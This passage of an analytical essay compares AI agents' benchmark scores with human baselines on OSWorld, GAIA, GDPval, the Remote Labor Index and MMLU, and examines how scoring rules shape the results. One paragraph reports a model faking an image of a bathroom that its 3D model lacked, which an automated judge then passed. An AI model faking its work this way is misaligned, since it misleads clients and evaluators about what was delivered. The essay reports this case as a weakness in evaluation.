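Mialon and colleagues don't give a number of testers either, but their percentages for age and sex fit a group of 23 people. Two annotators checked each new question, and the human score covers only questions that at least one of them got right. This rule would raise the score by less than a point if all the questions were equally hard, but it removes the questions that people find hardest, so the effect could be larger.

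### When agents caught up

Agents had reached the students' score on OSWorld by December 2025, when Simular's Agent S3 scored 72.6 percent. Anthropic's models caught up in February 2026. The website Greverse reports 72.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 72.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, up from 14.9 percent for an earlier Claude model in October 2024. All three models effectively tied with the students, since their leads amounted to about one task in 369.

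By August 2026 agents were clearly ahead of people. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results, lists the best agent at 90.2 percent and Claude Fable 5 at 86.0 percent. These results come from a corrected version of the benchmark, on which people might also do better. Claude Fable 5 could also take up to 100 steps per task, while the agents in the original paper could take 15. Neither change seems likely to account for a rise from 12 to 90 percent. OpenAI has since said its GPT-6 Astra sets a new frontier in computer and browser use.

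The best agent in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) answered 64.8 percent of 165 GAIA questions correctly, 27 points below the annotators. It used Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025, so the result is weak evidence about agents in late 2026.

WebArena has two human scores, ten points apart, so it is hard to say what score an agent would need to outperform people. Results on Online-Mind2Web, a newer test of ordinary web tasks, suggest that agents now handle such work well. According to Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards*, human evaluators judged that the top agent in August 2026 succeeded in 97.7 percent of the test's 300 tasks on live websites.

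### A blind choice between two pieces of work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks from 44 occupations that people do mainly on computers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as reports, spreadsheets and slides. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average, with a median of five hours for the 220 tasks in the published comparison. Another expert in the same occupation then read the request and ranked the unlabelled outputs. Comparisons took more than an hour on average.

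This scoring rule works more like a persuasion experiment than a test with a pass mark. Neither uses an answer key. In both, a person does the same job as the AI, other people respond to the results, and the AI only has to do better than the person. Imperfect work can win if the professional's work is worse, just as an AI that moves opinion by five points beats a person who moves it by four. The main difference is that a preference doesn't show how much better the winning work was.

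GDPval's main score is the percentage of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. Two equally good workers would each win half of the comparisons that aren't ties, so an AI exactly as good as the professionals would score slightly above 50 percent:

*score of an equal worker = 50% + ½ × share of ties*

If a tenth of the comparisons were ties, this would be 55 percent.

In the first results, from October 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 47.6 percent, a little below the professionals. By December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9 percent, a figure that *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) examines. Agents therefore went from nearly level with experienced professionals to clearly ahead on tasks that typically take hours, only months after METR had put GPT-5's time horizon at about two hours. A later version by Artificial Analysis ranks models against each other and placed Claude Opus 5.5 first in autumn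 2026. It has no human score, so it can't show how much further ahead of professionals the models have moved.

The 70.9 percent figure isn't good evidence of superiority at the whole job, because the instructions contain everything the worker needs, which is rare in an office. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42 percent of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. Brand and Burnham (2026) likewise argue in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that such self-contained tasks can't show that AI could automate a profession.

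The comparison was not perfectly blind, because graders could sometimes recognise a model by its style and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Human graders agreed with each other only 71 percent of the time. Random disagreement pushes scores toward 50 percent, which raises the score of whichever side is behind. If three in ten verdicts were random, a model whose work was always worse would still win 15 percent of comparisons.

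### The same work under two scoring rules

GPT-5's score depends heavily on whether its work has to be better than the professional's or only acceptable. Experts preferred its work to the professional's in 39 percent of comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues then asked other experts to rate a sample of the outputs that had lost. About 29 percent of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". In another 23 percent, the new expert thought GPT-5's version was better. In the remaining 48 percent or so, the expert found GPT-5's work acceptable but the professional's stronger.

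Suppose that GPT-5 lost all of the other 61 percent of comparisons. The share of its outputs that were unfit for use would then be

*0.61 × 0.29 = 0.18*

GPT-5 would therefore score 39 percent if it had to beat a professional, but about 82 percent if its work only had to be usable. Nobody rated the professionals' work for usability, though it would probably have scored higher than 82 percent. A pass mark can be easier to meet than a comparison with a person, depending on where researchers set it.

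The choice of rule also changes how useful GPT-5 appears to an employer. The professionals took an average of 404 minutes per task. GPT-5 took about four and a half, but an expert needed another 109 to check the result. If the expert then redid every task on which GPT-5 had not beaten the professional, the average time would be

*4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes*

This saves only 11 percent. If the expert redid only the unusable work, the average would fall to about 186 minutes, which saves more than half.

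OSWorld 2.0, a harder successor to OSWorld, scores the same runs in two ways. Epoch AI describes it as 108 tasks, each with many checkpoints, that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints an agent passes, while the strict score counts only the tasks in which it passes all of them. Steel.dev lists both scores for two agents, as reported by their developers.

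| Agent | Partial score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% |

Claude scores 36 points lower under the strict rule than under partial scoring, and Sai scores 45 points lower, for the same work. The partial score is the closer equivalent of the average shift in opinion used to score persuaders. By that measure, both agents would score about 75 percent, and neither would seem weak. The two rows aren't directly comparable, however, because Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading for its run.

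The two scores also show that Claude's errors are concentrated in certain tasks. If each task had ten checkpoints and Claude had an independent 77.9 percent chance of passing each one, it would complete only 8 percent of the tasks. It actually completes five times as many.

### Freelance projects that a client would accept

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 complete freelance projects, including 3D models, animated videos, architectural plans and data analysis. Most came from freelancers on Upwork, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours there. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200.

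The agent gets the client's brief and files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent succeeds if a majority judge that its work is at least as good and that a reasonable client would accept it.

In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded in 2.5 percent of projects. Across the agents, about 46 percent of the work was of poor quality, 36 percent was incomplete and 18 percent included corrupted files. Some work had more than one of these problems. Some videos lasted 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes.

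Scores have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reported the jump in July 2026 and put the top score at 16.1 percent, which differs from the paper's figure by less than one project. The newer agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the work before delivery, so some of the improvement comes from this setup rather than the models.

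The table compares the index with GDPval.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Median human time | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Typical work | Documents, spreadsheets and slides | Design, 3D models, video, audio and data |
| Who judges | An expert who doesn't know which work is human | Three evaluators who know which work is human |
| The AI succeeds if | The expert prefers its work or calls a tie | Its work is at least as good and a client would accept it |
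| GPT-5 | 39% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 2.5% |

GPT-5.2 beats professionals on one test and almost always fails on the other. The scoring rules are similar, since both tests compare the AI's work with a professional's and count a tie as a success, but the tasks are very different. A corrupted file or an 8-second video would lose under any reasonable rule, so much of the gap must come from the tasks. Some of the rest probably comes from the requirement that a client would accept the work, and some may come from evaluators knowing which version was human.

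How judges apply a rule can matter as much as the rule itself. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its overall success rate for four earlier agents matched the human evaluators'. It then passed far too many projects by newer models. It passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 6.3 and 8.3 percent for human evaluators. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that its 3D model did not contain. Catching this requires opening and inspecting the 3D model, which current AI judges don't do reliably.

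The index also has no ordinary human score, because the freelancer's work is the reference and therefore can't fail. A second freelancer with the same brief would sometimes produce worse work, or work the client would reject. If second freelancers succeeded in 60 percent of projects, a score of 15.8 percent would be about a quarter of the human rate. Hiring a few dozen of them to repeat a sample of the projects would make the index much easier to interpret.

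The agents' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a project had taken a person increased, so the Center for AI Safety concluded that a METR-style time horizon doesn't suit this kind of work. The agents still can't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can produce some digital art in minutes that takes a person hours. In GDPval, by contrast, models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. Task length therefore explains some of the weakness of agents in office work and programming, but apparently none of it in this broader mix of freelance projects.

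### Laypeople and expert software tasks

Persuasion researchers have measured laypeople and experts on the same task, but none of these agent tests gave expert software work to people without the relevant skills and reported how often they succeeded. Even the tests of everyday tasks recruited people who were likely to succeed. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an average user may not know what a merge request (another name for a pull request) is, though some WebArena tasks depend on knowing this.

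The nearest substitute is an exam. Mialon and colleagues cite three scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects:

- people who were not specialists got 34.5 percent
- GPT-4 got 86.4 percent
- experts would get an estimated 89.8 percent

GPT-4 thus did far better than non-specialists and slightly worse than experts. Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25 percent. Non-specialists scored 9.5 points above that and experts 64.8, so the non-specialists' gain over guessing was about 15 percent of the experts' gain. In the 2026 persuasion experiment, random laypeople had more than half the effect of elite debaters.

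A programming task leaves much less room for lucky guesses than an exam. Most adults would probably score close to zero on software tasks that take a professional several hours. Against a baseline of the general public, o3-mini's score of 0 percent on OpenAI's pull requests would have been roughly a tie, and an agent that completed one in ten would have been well ahead.

Testing laypeople on these tasks would be fairly cheap, since most would soon realise that they couldn't do them. Researchers could give a few hundred crowd workers a sample of METR's tasks, from the shortest to those of an hour or two, and pay them for their time plus a bonus for success. The researchers would have to stop participants from using AI, because laypeople with a coding agent might now complete many of the tasks, and their scores would then mostly reflect the agent's ability.
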